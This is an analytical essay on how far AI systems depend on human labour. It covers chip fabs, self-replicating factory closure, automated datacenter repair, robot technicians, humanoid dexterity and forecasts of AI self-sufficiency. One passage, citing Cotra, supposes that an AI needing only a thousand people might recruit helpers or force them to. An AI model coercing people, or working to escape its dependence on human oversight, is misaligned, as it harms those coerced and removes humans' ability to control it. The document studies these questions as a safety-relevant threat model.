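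Cotra's second reply, that a general machine could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, applies to the rare faults. Copies of an AI system in different fabs could also share what they learned, which human technicians at rival companies can't easily do. How quickly the system learns depends on how soon it finds out whether a repair worked. Measurements between steps can show this within hours for some repairs. A defect that shows up only in the finished chip may take three months to appear, so a system that needs each result before planning its next attempt gets about four attempts a year.

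The two replies work best together and over time. If fabs train AI systems for years while technicians are still there to correct them, fewer faults will be unfamiliar. In Lee's scenario, the workers disappear all at once, and today's fabs would have nothing ready to replace them.

### A factory on the Moon

Even a fab that could run itself would be only one part of a system that makes its own machines. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, materials and knowledge that such a system can supply for itself.

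The classic design comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. One of its teams planned a lunar factory that would build more factories, as von Neumann's automaton builds more automata, but from raw soil instead of ready-made parts. Rockets would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil and take it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. A fabrication plant would turn metals and molten rock into parts, other robots would assemble them into machines, and solar cells would supply the power. In one version, the factory would build a complete copy of itself. In another, the seed would first grow into a much larger factory, then make products or more seeds.

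The team asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it needed, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. It thought the factory could realistically make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts by mass. The rest, including microchips, precision instruments and bearings, would come from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamins", because a body needs only small amounts of vitamins but must get them from outside.

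A few per cent becomes a lot when the factory keeps doubling. If its starting mass is M, its closure is c and it doubles n times, it needs

imports = (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1).

A factory that starts at 100 tonnes with 96 per cent closure grows to 102,400 tonnes after ten doublings and needs about 4,100 tonnes from outside (0.04 × 100 × 1,023).

| Closure | Imports for the first doubling | Imports for the tenth doubling | Total over ten doublings |
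|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 512 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes |

The imports have to double along with the factory. Suppose a 100-tonne factory could double every year, but Earth sends only 4 tonnes a year. At 96 per cent closure, that is enough for 100 tonnes of new machinery a year, so after ten years the factory weighs 1,100 tonnes instead of 102,400. If the shipments end, it can't grow at all, and its machines gradually fail for lack of spare chips.

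Closure by mass also makes the missing share look easier to produce than it is, because the 4,100 tonnes would be the hardest parts to make. Microchips weigh very little, but making even one takes an entire fab. One of ASML's newest lithography machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole lunar seed. A factory could therefore have a closure of 96 per cent and still be far from being able to make its own computers.

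On Earth, the economy already makes all its own parts and materials, but it relies on human labour to do so. Machines that took over the existing mines, fabs and suppliers wouldn't have to fit an industrial civilisation into 100 tonnes, but they would have to do all the jobs that people do now.

### Twenty-one technologies

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tried to list what machines would need to do this. He used ChatGPT's suggestions and his own knowledge to arrive at 21 technologies in five groups:

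- Looking after hardware (seven), including self-diagnosis, repair, spare parts, manufacturing and self-replication.
- Managing resources (three): supplying energy, using it efficiently, and acquiring materials.
- Recognising and sensing the surroundings (two).
- Learning and adapting (four), including reinforcement learning.
- Communicating and cooperating (five), including ethical judgement.

The list is a useful reminder that an AI system needs spare parts and protection from the weather as well as intelligence. But the items differ greatly in scope. Reinforcement learning already existed and is widely used, while self-replication includes most of the other items.

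Yamakawa then had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They did this for four situations: with people helping on the spot, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased. The models rated self-replication, acquiring resources and ethics among the hardest. Yamakawa concluded that AI systems, starting from the technology of the time, would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent of human support.

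In the fifth run, the second with Gemini, the model reversed the order, rating the technologies hardest with people helping and easiest in space with no people, where most scored 2.5. Yamakawa kept this result, discussed possible reasons for it with Gemini, and suggested that space has plentiful sunlight, few regulations and stable temperatures. The last reason is doubtful, because equipment near Earth can heat and cool by more than 100 degrees as it passes in and out of sunlight. The models were also told to assume that people had already solved the basic problems of building facilities in space, which removes much of the difficulty.

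The same model gave opposite answers when it ran this method twice, so the method reveals little about how long anything will take. The agreement among the other four runs doesn't help much, because the models learned from largely the same kinds of text and may be repeating the same common opinion. None of them had measured anything. Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much, though he adds that human predictions often lack clear reasoning too. I would still use the list, but I would disregard the hundred-year figure.

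### How many people does AI need?

The number of people who sustain today's AI would be a better measure, but Cotra's figure of tens of millions is only a guess. She has asked for a count of the people, machines and power stations the AI stack needs, and for measures of how automated a company such as TSMC already is and how many people could die today without any effect on AI. Repeating the count every few years would show whether AI's dependence on people is shrinking. She also thinks the number matters for safety, because an AI system that needed only a thousand people might find enough who were willing to help, or force them to.

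The hard part of such a count is deciding whom to include. Suppose a copper mine has 1,000 workers and 1 per cent of its copper goes into AI hardware and power lines. By share of output, AI depends on ten of them, but ten people can't run the mine. If every other customer disappeared, the mine might manage with 200 workers if it were reorganised on a smaller scale, and would need all 1,000 if it weren't. The same problem arises at every fab, port and power station, so a guess of tens of millions could be right under one definition and wrong by a factor of a hundred under another.

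## Can machines keep themselves and their data centres running?

Software can now keep a large AI system running through most hardware failures, but people still make nearly all the physical repairs. A data centre should be one of the easier parts of the AI stack to automate, because it is indoors, with flat floors and long rows of identical machines, most of which report their own faults.

### Six steps in a repair

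Suppose a memory chip fails at three in the morning, in the middle of a training run. The chip is part of a GPU, the kind of processor that does most of the calculations for AI. A full repair takes six steps:

1. Detection. Monitoring software notices the errors.
2. Diagnosis. Software compares error messages, temperatures and test results to work out which part is at fault.
3. Isolation. Software takes the server out of the run and puts a spare one in its place.
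4. Replacement. A technician walks to the rack and swaps the part.
5. Testing. Software works the server hard for several hours and returns it to service if it passes.
6. Restocking. People make, order and deliver another part.

When the fault is in a program, an engineer or an AI agent can write a correction or restore the last version that worked, without fetching any physical parts.

The training run can continue after the third step, but the data centre also needs the other three, or it will eventually run out of spare servers.

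### How often training runs fail

In most large training runs, thousands of GPUs work in sync and exchange results after each step. If one stops, they all stop and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. This used to waste a lot of time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites OPT-175B, an early Meta language model, for which dealing with failures took up 56 per cent of the training time.

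Meta did much better with a later model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected, and says that the run needed significant manual work only three times, or once every 18 days. But that figure only covers getting the run going again, and technicians presumably still had to replace broken parts.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

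| Cluster | Time between failures | Failures a day per 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs | 3.2 days | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 0.5 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 0.3 |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 0.8 |

The third row assumes eight GPUs per server. The rows don't all count the same kinds of failure, because the smallest cluster's record covers only those that show up in the GPUs' own error codes. At the third row's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, so Meta's estimate of 18 minutes is fairly pessimistic, though other estimates are similar.

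A cluster that failed every 18 minutes and took ten minutes to recover each time would train for only 44 per cent of the time. Meta's engineers therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. The group fetches the current model from the others, contributes nothing to the next update while it catches up, and then rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs this cut the pause to three minutes, which would raise the useful time to 80 per cent. People had to recognise that the old method would not work at this size and invent this one, which runs without them once it is in place.

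Some failures need no repair, because restarting the job on the same hardware fixes them. *Leto* (2026) cites figures of 22.7 per cent of failures fixed this way in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. The figures probably differ because the hardware differed and each study counted different things as failures. But IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

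Only two of the 678 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU run came from the cooling system. This is weak evidence that cooling needs little attention, because maintenance workers may usually service the pumps and fans before they fail.

### Wrong answers without an error message

Faults are harder to detect when a processor gives a wrong answer and reports nothing unusual. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Because the GPUs pool their results, one bad number can spread through the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption happened every week or two while the company was training Gemini.

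Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to silent corruption and similar numerical problems. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two trillion had suddenly become enormous. The engineers worked out which server held those numbers and tested it.

They also built a tool that makes servers repeat the same training calculation, so that any server with a different result can be flagged as possibly faulty. This resembles von Neumann's majority vote, and it uses computing time that could have gone into training.

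Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that a diagnostic tool from Nvidia, the GPU maker, caught only 70 per cent of such faults. Finding one faulty machine took more than eight hours of stress testing. Their system often avoids the search by removing a whole group of about eight machines, although usually only one or two are at fault. On a job with 9,600 GPUs the waste is small, and ByteDance kept one such job doing useful work 97 per cent of the time for three months. An automated system can therefore work around a fault without diagnosing it, as long as it has enough spare machines, but a person or another system still has to find out later which of the eight was broken.

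Automatic maintenance can also cause faults. At ByteDance, a diagnostic program removed a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed fixed, and training slowed until engineers found the cause.

### Keeping software working

Programs don't wear out, but they stop working when something around them changes. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that run research experiments. In one series, more than 55 per cent of the experiments failed after the agents wrote code using features that had been dropped from the newest version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The system's Supervisor identified the missing features and added notes about their replacements to a file that the agents read. In another series, 45 per cent of the first 15 experiments failed because the agents were passing data to a program in the wrong form. A note in the same file brought the error rate below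 10 per cent within three experiments, though that is a very small sample for measuring a rate.

These faults are easy to notice because the program crashes with a message. Long-term maintenance is harder to test, since a change can work today and cause trouble months later. SWE-CI, a benchmark from March 2026, gives agents 100 tasks that each follow a real program through an average of nearly eight months of development. In more than half of the tasks, most of the models first tested broke something that had worked before. Better models have come out since, so these results may understate what current models can do.

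Keeping a running service working properly is a related job. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), agents had to notice problems in a set of small online services, find the cause and fix it. They completed 25 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 38 per cent within three. The 2024 models had no difficulty with routine commands, but did worse as the tasks moved from detecting a fault to fixing its cause.

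When a training job fails just after somebody has changed its code, it is often unclear whether the code or the hardware caused the failure. ByteDance's system can go back to the earlier code and try again. If the job then works, the new code was probably the cause. This repair is simple and reliable, but it discards the intended improvement, which somebody then has to write again.

Over three months, ByteDance's automatic system dealt with 38,236 failures that had a clear error message and 5,948 that did not. In the same period, people stopped training jobs 9,582 times to change the code or data. Those stops are part of making a better model, and a machine that only had to keep an old training program running would not need them.

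### Telling the technician what to replace

Google has automated much of the fault diagnosis for its AI servers. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company had used for six months in more than 50 clusters. Each server has over 100 replaceable parts. The system treats the server as a network of connected parts, attaches every test result and error message to the part it came from, and estimates how likely each part is to be faulty. The connections matter because several linked GPUs with the same symptom suggest a fault in something they share.

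The system then prescribes a repair for a technician to carry out. If it flags a processor as the likely fault, for example, the technician first takes the processor out and puts it back. If the server fails its tests again, the technician swaps the processor and, if that fails too, the motherboard. Cases that take too long go to expert technicians.

Google compared this with the hundreds of rules its engineers had written by hand. Average repair time fell by 18 per cent on servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs and by 16 per cent on servers with Google's own chips. The 18 per cent figure comes from only 225 repairs, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 per cent. Automatic diagnosis covered 94 per cent of cases on the H100 servers and 83 per cent on the servers with Google's chips, leaving the rest to people.

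The system learned from records of technicians' work and from faults that experts had labelled. This fits Cotra's expectation that companies will train AI on skilled workers' tasks while the workers are still there. But the knowledge has to be updated with each generation of hardware. On servers with a newer Nvidia GPU, the system was right in 72 per cent of cases when the hardware went on general sale and in 94 per cent four months later. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a similar problem with new AI chips, whose unfamiliar failures often required experts to read the logs by hand.

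Wen and colleagues see their work as a step towards "self-healing" data centres. Repairs took 18 per cent less time, but people still have to go to the rack and do them by hand.

### Meta's robot technicians

Meta is testing whether robots can make that walk. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relies on interviews that WIRED held with current and former Meta workers, describes trials of three kinds of work:

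- Swapping network cables. Two robots with two arms each, from Watney Robotics, have worked on this in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025.
- Reseating components. Machines from ABB do this at a site in New Albany, Ohio.
- Switching servers off and on. Meta is testing an arm from Kinova for this job.

After more than a year, the cabling robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. One worker told WIRED that a successful cabling system could remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned this one person's estimate for some roles into a headline about up to 80 per cent of "human workload".

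Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their black-and-white cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. Workers complain that robots spend too long charging, and people have to move some of them between buildings. Meta could fix several of these problems with better cameras, more batteries and tidier floors. Dense cabling is a more serious obstacle. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of machine that new AI data centres contain. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

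Meta also uses a small device that does nothing but press the power button on a Mac Mini or a similar computer. These computers lack the separate controller that can restart most servers over the network.

Diego Galar, a professor who studies maintenance, thinks this problem is very general. In Maintworld's *The Last Technician* he argues that engineers have always designed equipment around the human body, including how far an arm can reach and what an eye can see. Technicians also make up for poor design without noticing, by changing their posture or improvising a tool. Robots can't do this, so they are now widely used to inspect equipment but seldom to repair it, which he blames more on the equipment than on the robots. He also notes that the 2025 standard on how to make equipment easy to maintain doesn't specify who will do the maintenance, and in practice assumes a person.

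Tape libraries support his argument. Robots have fetched and loaded their data tapes for decades, because the makers designed the shelves, drives and cartridges for a robot to handle. A server whose parts slid out on rails and connected without loose cables would be much easier for a robot to repair. But data centre owners have little reason to pay for such servers until they have robots that can use them, and the robots are not worth much until the servers exist. A company as large as Meta or Google could order both at once.

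Large sites employ few people for their size. Information Age reports that Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at its $50 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, after 7,500 during construction. The backers of a large planned site in Queensland, where Anthropic will be the main tenant, expect 1,400 direct jobs. Most AI data centres apparently employ between 15 and 300 people. These totals include workers other than technicians and leave out the manufacturers' staff who repair the parts that technicians send back.

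Meta says it needs more workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year. It may therefore add both robots and technicians, as Lee expects companies to do.

### Robots that repair robots

If robots took over the repairs, they would need repairs themselves. *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021), a University of Sheffield thesis, addresses this problem for places such as nuclear waste sites, where contamination makes it undesirable to bring a robot out for repair. The robots are built from modules, and when a module fails, the robot or a teammate diagnoses the fault and swaps the module. A reliability model helps to decide how many spares of each kind the team should carry, and another program assigns repairs to robots. The thesis offers design principles and algorithms, but people would have to supply the robots and the spare modules.

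Some robots can already replace one of their own parts. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that changes its own battery in about three minutes. UBTech had designed the battery, the robot's back and the charging station to make this possible.

A robot can also recover from damage without replacing any parts. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2015, Antoine Cully and his colleagues broke or removed one leg of a six-legged robot, and it learned to walk again. Before the damage, a computer simulation had produced about 13,000 ways of walking. The injured robot tried one that was predicted to work well, measured its speed, lowered its estimates for similar gaits if the result was poor, and tried another. It usually found a gait that worked within two minutes, without identifying what was broken. The researchers supplied the simulation, the list of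 features that distinguish one gait from another, and the goal of walking fast. The method postpones a repair, since the leg remains broken or missing.

Researchers at Columbia University went further in July 2025 with what they call robot metabolism. Their robots are made of identical bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnets at both ends. Single bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes, which then folded into three-dimensional ones. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved about two-thirds faster downhill. Robots could also shed a bar that no longer worked and take in a new one. People made the bars, each of which contains motors, a battery and electronics, so in the terms of von Neumann's automaton they are very large ready-made parts.

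None of these robots makes a motor. Suppose Lee is right that a humanoid's elbow motor might wear out every week, that the robot works 100 hours in that week, and that another robot needs five hours to fit a new motor. In general, if each robot works m hours between failures and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, the fleet spends a share

r / m

of its working time on repairing itself. Here that is 5 per cent, which a fleet could easily afford. Even robots that took ten times as long over the job would have half their time left for other work. But each robot would use up 52 elbow motors a year, so a million robots would need 52 million. For a fleet like this, the supply of motors would be a bigger problem than the labour of fitting them.

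### Humanoids and the sense of touch

Most of the world's equipment suits the human body, so many companies are building human-shaped robots. Makers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, and many went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions. Makers seldom publish how many hours their robots work between failures or what a repair costs, although Lee's argument about upkeep depends on both.

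One of the more detailed accounts comes from the American company Figure, whose humanoid robots loaded metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina for about 11 months. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, and that the forearm, which has to hold many small motors and cables in a tight space, was the part most likely to fail. The work was useful, but the robots repeated one task with parts that arrived in known positions, whereas a data centre technician may have to deal with a bent pin and a leaking hose on the same day.

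Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot and once ran MIT's AI laboratory, doubts that humanoids will soon learn such work. Several companies plan to train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objects that people rely on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, and about four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips. He adds that computers learned to recognise speech and images from large amounts of data only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

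One reply is that other senses can stand in for touch. Surgeons have operated through robots for more than two decades, mostly without being able to feel through the instruments, and have learned to judge how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue stretch. A robot can also have cameras in its wrists and estimate forces from the current its motors draw. Better control software could extract more information from these signals. This fits Cotra's view that software holds humanoids back more than hardware does. A defender of Brooks could answer that the surgeons interpreted what they saw using a lifetime of experience with touch.

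The match experiment supports the reply more than Brooks allows, because the person with numb fingers did light the match. A slow repairer may be good enough when there is no technician, but a clumsy one that damages one connector in 50 on an expensive server could make more work than it saves.

Companies could test fairly directly whether the hands or the software are to blame by having a skilled technician try to recable a GB300 system through a robot's cameras and hands. If the technician succeeded every time, the robot's body would be good enough and only its software would need to improve. Repeated failure would support Brooks's view. Galar remarks that if people can't do a task reliably by remote control of a robot, nobody will be able to automate it safely.

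### Which failures still need a person?

On this evidence, machines and people now divide the work roughly as follows.

| Failure | What happens today |
|---|---|
| A fault that goes away after a restart | Machines deal with it |
| A program that fails after a change | Machines can restore the old version; an engineer or an agent has to correct the new one |
| A broken server in a training run | Machines work around it; a technician repairs it |
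| A loose card or a bad cable | A technician fixes it; robots are trying in supervised trials |
| Silent data corruption | Machines catch part of it; engineers trace the rest |
| An unfamiliar fault in new hardware | Experts investigate |
| A fault in the power or cooling plant | Electricians and mechanics repair it |

The third row is the most likely to mislead, because the run looks as if nothing had happened. Progress on the fourth would matter most over the next few years, because reseating parts and changing cables make up a large share of ordinary repairs.

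*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) models a data centre in orbit that no technician could visit. Robots would do every routine repair by swapping whole units that people had designed for the purpose. A one-megawatt site would need about 70 replacements a year and 6.6 tonnes of supplies, more than a tenth of its own mass. A one-gigawatt site, the size of the largest AI data centres on Earth, would need about 190 replacements a day. It would also need warehouses, repair shops and technical staff, so the design still depends on people at full scale. Nobody has built such a site, and the figures depend on assumed failure rates.

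An ordinary data centre could run for a while without its technicians. If 2 to 5 per cent of its servers broke down each month, as IBM's figures suggest, and none were repaired or replaced, half would be gone after one to three years. Software could move work to the remaining servers. But this assumes that the site still has power and cooling. If everyone died, as in Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, the grid would fail long before most of the servers did, and the site's generators would run only until their diesel ran out.

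## Forecasts of when the dependence could end

Forecasts of when machines could do without people range from about five years to never. Most of the dates that made the news in November 2026 were for the automation of AI research, which is a narrower goal. A system that could do all of that research might still need people for physical work such as electrical repairs. Few people have put dates on automated production or full self-sufficiency.

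### What each forecaster is predicting

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about AI taking over its own research, published its latest forecast on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. This is almost the same as Cotra's parity threshold. The update also predicts when AI could automate all white-collar work, which excludes mining, wiring and repairs.

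Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts something closer to Ball's strong recursion, an AI system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argues that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and that AI can now handle tasks of that length. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* describes one of his examples, an Anthropic test in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Timing the training is enough to score that test, so a high score is weak evidence that AI can choose what to research. Clark also accepts that no AI system has yet produced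 a new paradigm like the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt says he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 because AI had begun to complete very large programming tasks that were easy and cheap to check. Thomas Kwa's estimate comes from a model with only eight parameters, which METR published in February 2026.

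In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, by about 2031. She expected AI production to come later. The AI 2027 scenario is faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, machines automate most of the economy by about 2029 in that scenario, and AI could survive without people by about 2030.

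Two surveys asked larger groups. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's views on artificial general intelligence. It defined this as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

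The table starts with AI research and ends with self-sufficiency.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, at METR | February 2026 | Machines do 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Greenblatt, at Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains a better successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
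| Cotra | 2026 | Parity in AI research | About four years away |
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated in September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
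| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Machines have automated most of the economy | About 2029 in the scenario |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
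| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10 to 20% never |

In her November essay, Cotra took seriously the possibility of a much faster pace of research. She wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation covers only research, and fabs and robots would still have to follow. But she expects very capable AI to solve the physical problems, so anyone who accepts both the essay and her January forecast should probably move the January dates earlier.

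### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave dates 69 years apart for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they could do every occupation. The first ability presumably implies the second, since an occupation consists of tasks. The researchers may have thought an occupation includes things beyond its tasks, such as responsibility for the result. More likely, many of them had no settled view and formed one based on the wording. Either way, a median year from this survey is a very rough guide.

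Definitions don't explain all the differences between the forecasts, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's event leaves out physical work, so it should be easier than self-sufficiency, but its experts expect it later than Cotra expects self-sufficiency. Their median of 2050 also assumes that the event happens before 2100, which they thought 80 per cent likely, so they gave it roughly half that chance, 40 per cent, of happening by 2050.

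Forecasts differ in whether the machines must already exist or only be possible to build. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires the robots to be in place, while AI Impacts asked only whether suitable machines could be built. Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from how soon they expect the robots to be in place. In their debate, she recalled him saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubted that there would be enough robots for it to operate.

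Forecasters also attach conditions. The AI Futures group assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and it calls such a slowdown incredibly urgent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two and also wants to slow down. If an event has a 60 per cent chance without a slowdown and almost none with one, and a slowdown is 30 per cent likely, the overall chance is about 42 per cent. People who quote the 60 per cent figure as an unconditional prediction ignore the possibility that warnings lead to a slowdown.

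The forecasts differ most on whether progress compounds. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now makes progress at about twice the old pace. The table compares holding that pace steady with doubling it every year. It covers two cases, in which AI research needs another five or 20 years of progress at the old pace before machines can do all of it.

| Progress still needed, at the old pace | Time at the old pace | Time at a steady double pace | Time if the pace also doubles every year |
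|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |

If progress compounds like this, the forecast date depends little on how much work remains. A forecaster who thinks the remaining problems are four times as hard arrives at a date only a year and a half later, compared with seven and a half years later if progress doesn't compound. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warning that small changes in the acceleration can move the dates dramatically. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures group's estimate, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

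Compounding could also stop partway. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists several ways this might happen, including a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, a failure to give AI the ability to learn continuously, and greater difficulty improving AI at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

### Twenty thousand robots

Physical growth takes time even when it compounds. If manufacturers make 20,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, annual output will reach 640,000 after five years and just over 20 million after ten. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time.

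| Output doubles every | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Time to reach 20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 million | 21 billion | 5 years |
| 1 year | 640,000 | 20 million | 10 years |
| 2 years | 113,000 | 640,000 | 20 years |

The figure of 21 billion robots a year can't be right, since that is more than two for every person alive, and growth would slow long before then. But 20 million a year is not outlandish, given that the world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year.

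The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. Starting from 13,000 robots, roughly the number makers shipped in 2025, delays every forecast date by about seven months.

With yearly doubling, the total number of robots ever made passes 100 million after 12 years and a billion after 15. This is consistent with Lee's view. He expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which already allows for very fast growth, but he doesn't think that period has started. Cotra described their disagreement the same way in the debate, saying it was about whether today's humanoids count and therefore whether a trend had begun.

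If output kept doubling and every robot lasted only a year, the number of working robots would pass 100 million about a year later than if none ever broke, because most robots at any time would be new. But customers wouldn't buy robots that lasted only a year, so output would stop doubling before the fleet reached that size.

In *A 2032 takeoff story*, a slower scenario on LessWrong, it takes until some time between 2028 and 2030 for household robots to reach the stage that Waymo's taxis had reached in 2025. On that schedule, useful robots would be on sale in a few years, but the large fleet would not exist yet.

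### Robots that build robots

Customers might matter less if robots did the manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss an "industrial explosion" that could follow an explosion in AI research. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worked out the idea in more detail for Forethought in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

- People do physical work under AI's direction, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
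- Robots replace those people. With today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, they estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year.
- Very small machines build things from atoms upwards, and could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

The first stage resembles the arrangement of earpieces and cameras that Cotra described to Lee. Lee didn't think people would tolerate it, and hoped they wouldn't.

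A little arithmetic shows what yearly doubling requires. Let b be the number of new robots that an average robot can build in a year, together with their share of the factories, mines and power stations that support them, and let L be a robot's average life in years. The fleet then grows at the rate

g = b − 1/L,

and doubles in ln 2 / g years. If b is 1 and robots last ten years, the fleet doubles in about nine months. If they last two years, it takes about 17 months. If they last one year, the fleet doesn't grow at all, because all its work goes into replacing itself. The same thing happens with two-year robots if half their time goes to other work, such as running data centres, and b falls to 0.5.

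Nobody knows b, and most of the difficulty is in what "together with their share" covers. Assembling a robot from finished motors might take other robots a few days. Making the motors, the machine tools that shape them and the steel for both would take far longer. As with NASA's lunar factory, any part that the robots can't make has to come from elsewhere, and that supply has to double as well.

Chip factories show how hard that would be. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. If fabs always took four years to build and the robot economy's need for chips doubled every year, that economy would need fifteen times as much fab capacity under construction as in operation. Chips for the robots' own circuits might not be a problem for some time, since phone makers already buy processors for more than a billion phones a year. But the chips that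 run the robots' AI could be a problem, because they are already scarce.

Robots working around the clock might build a fab in much less than four years, and very capable AI might redesign robots to need fewer scarce parts. A doubling time of a year is therefore possible, but only after AI can do all the thinking, robots can do all the physical work, and the robots last much longer than it takes to replace them. Hadshar and Davidson assume these conditions in order to estimate how fast growth would then be, so their estimate isn't evidence that the conditions will soon hold.

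### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Although their forecasts are about 40 years apart, Cotra and Lee would watch many of the same things over the next two or three years, including how many humanoid robots companies make. Cotra wants a graph of that number and another of how good robotic hands are getting. She would also ask whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is cost, which tends to fall as production grows; otherwise, somebody still has to work out how to build one.

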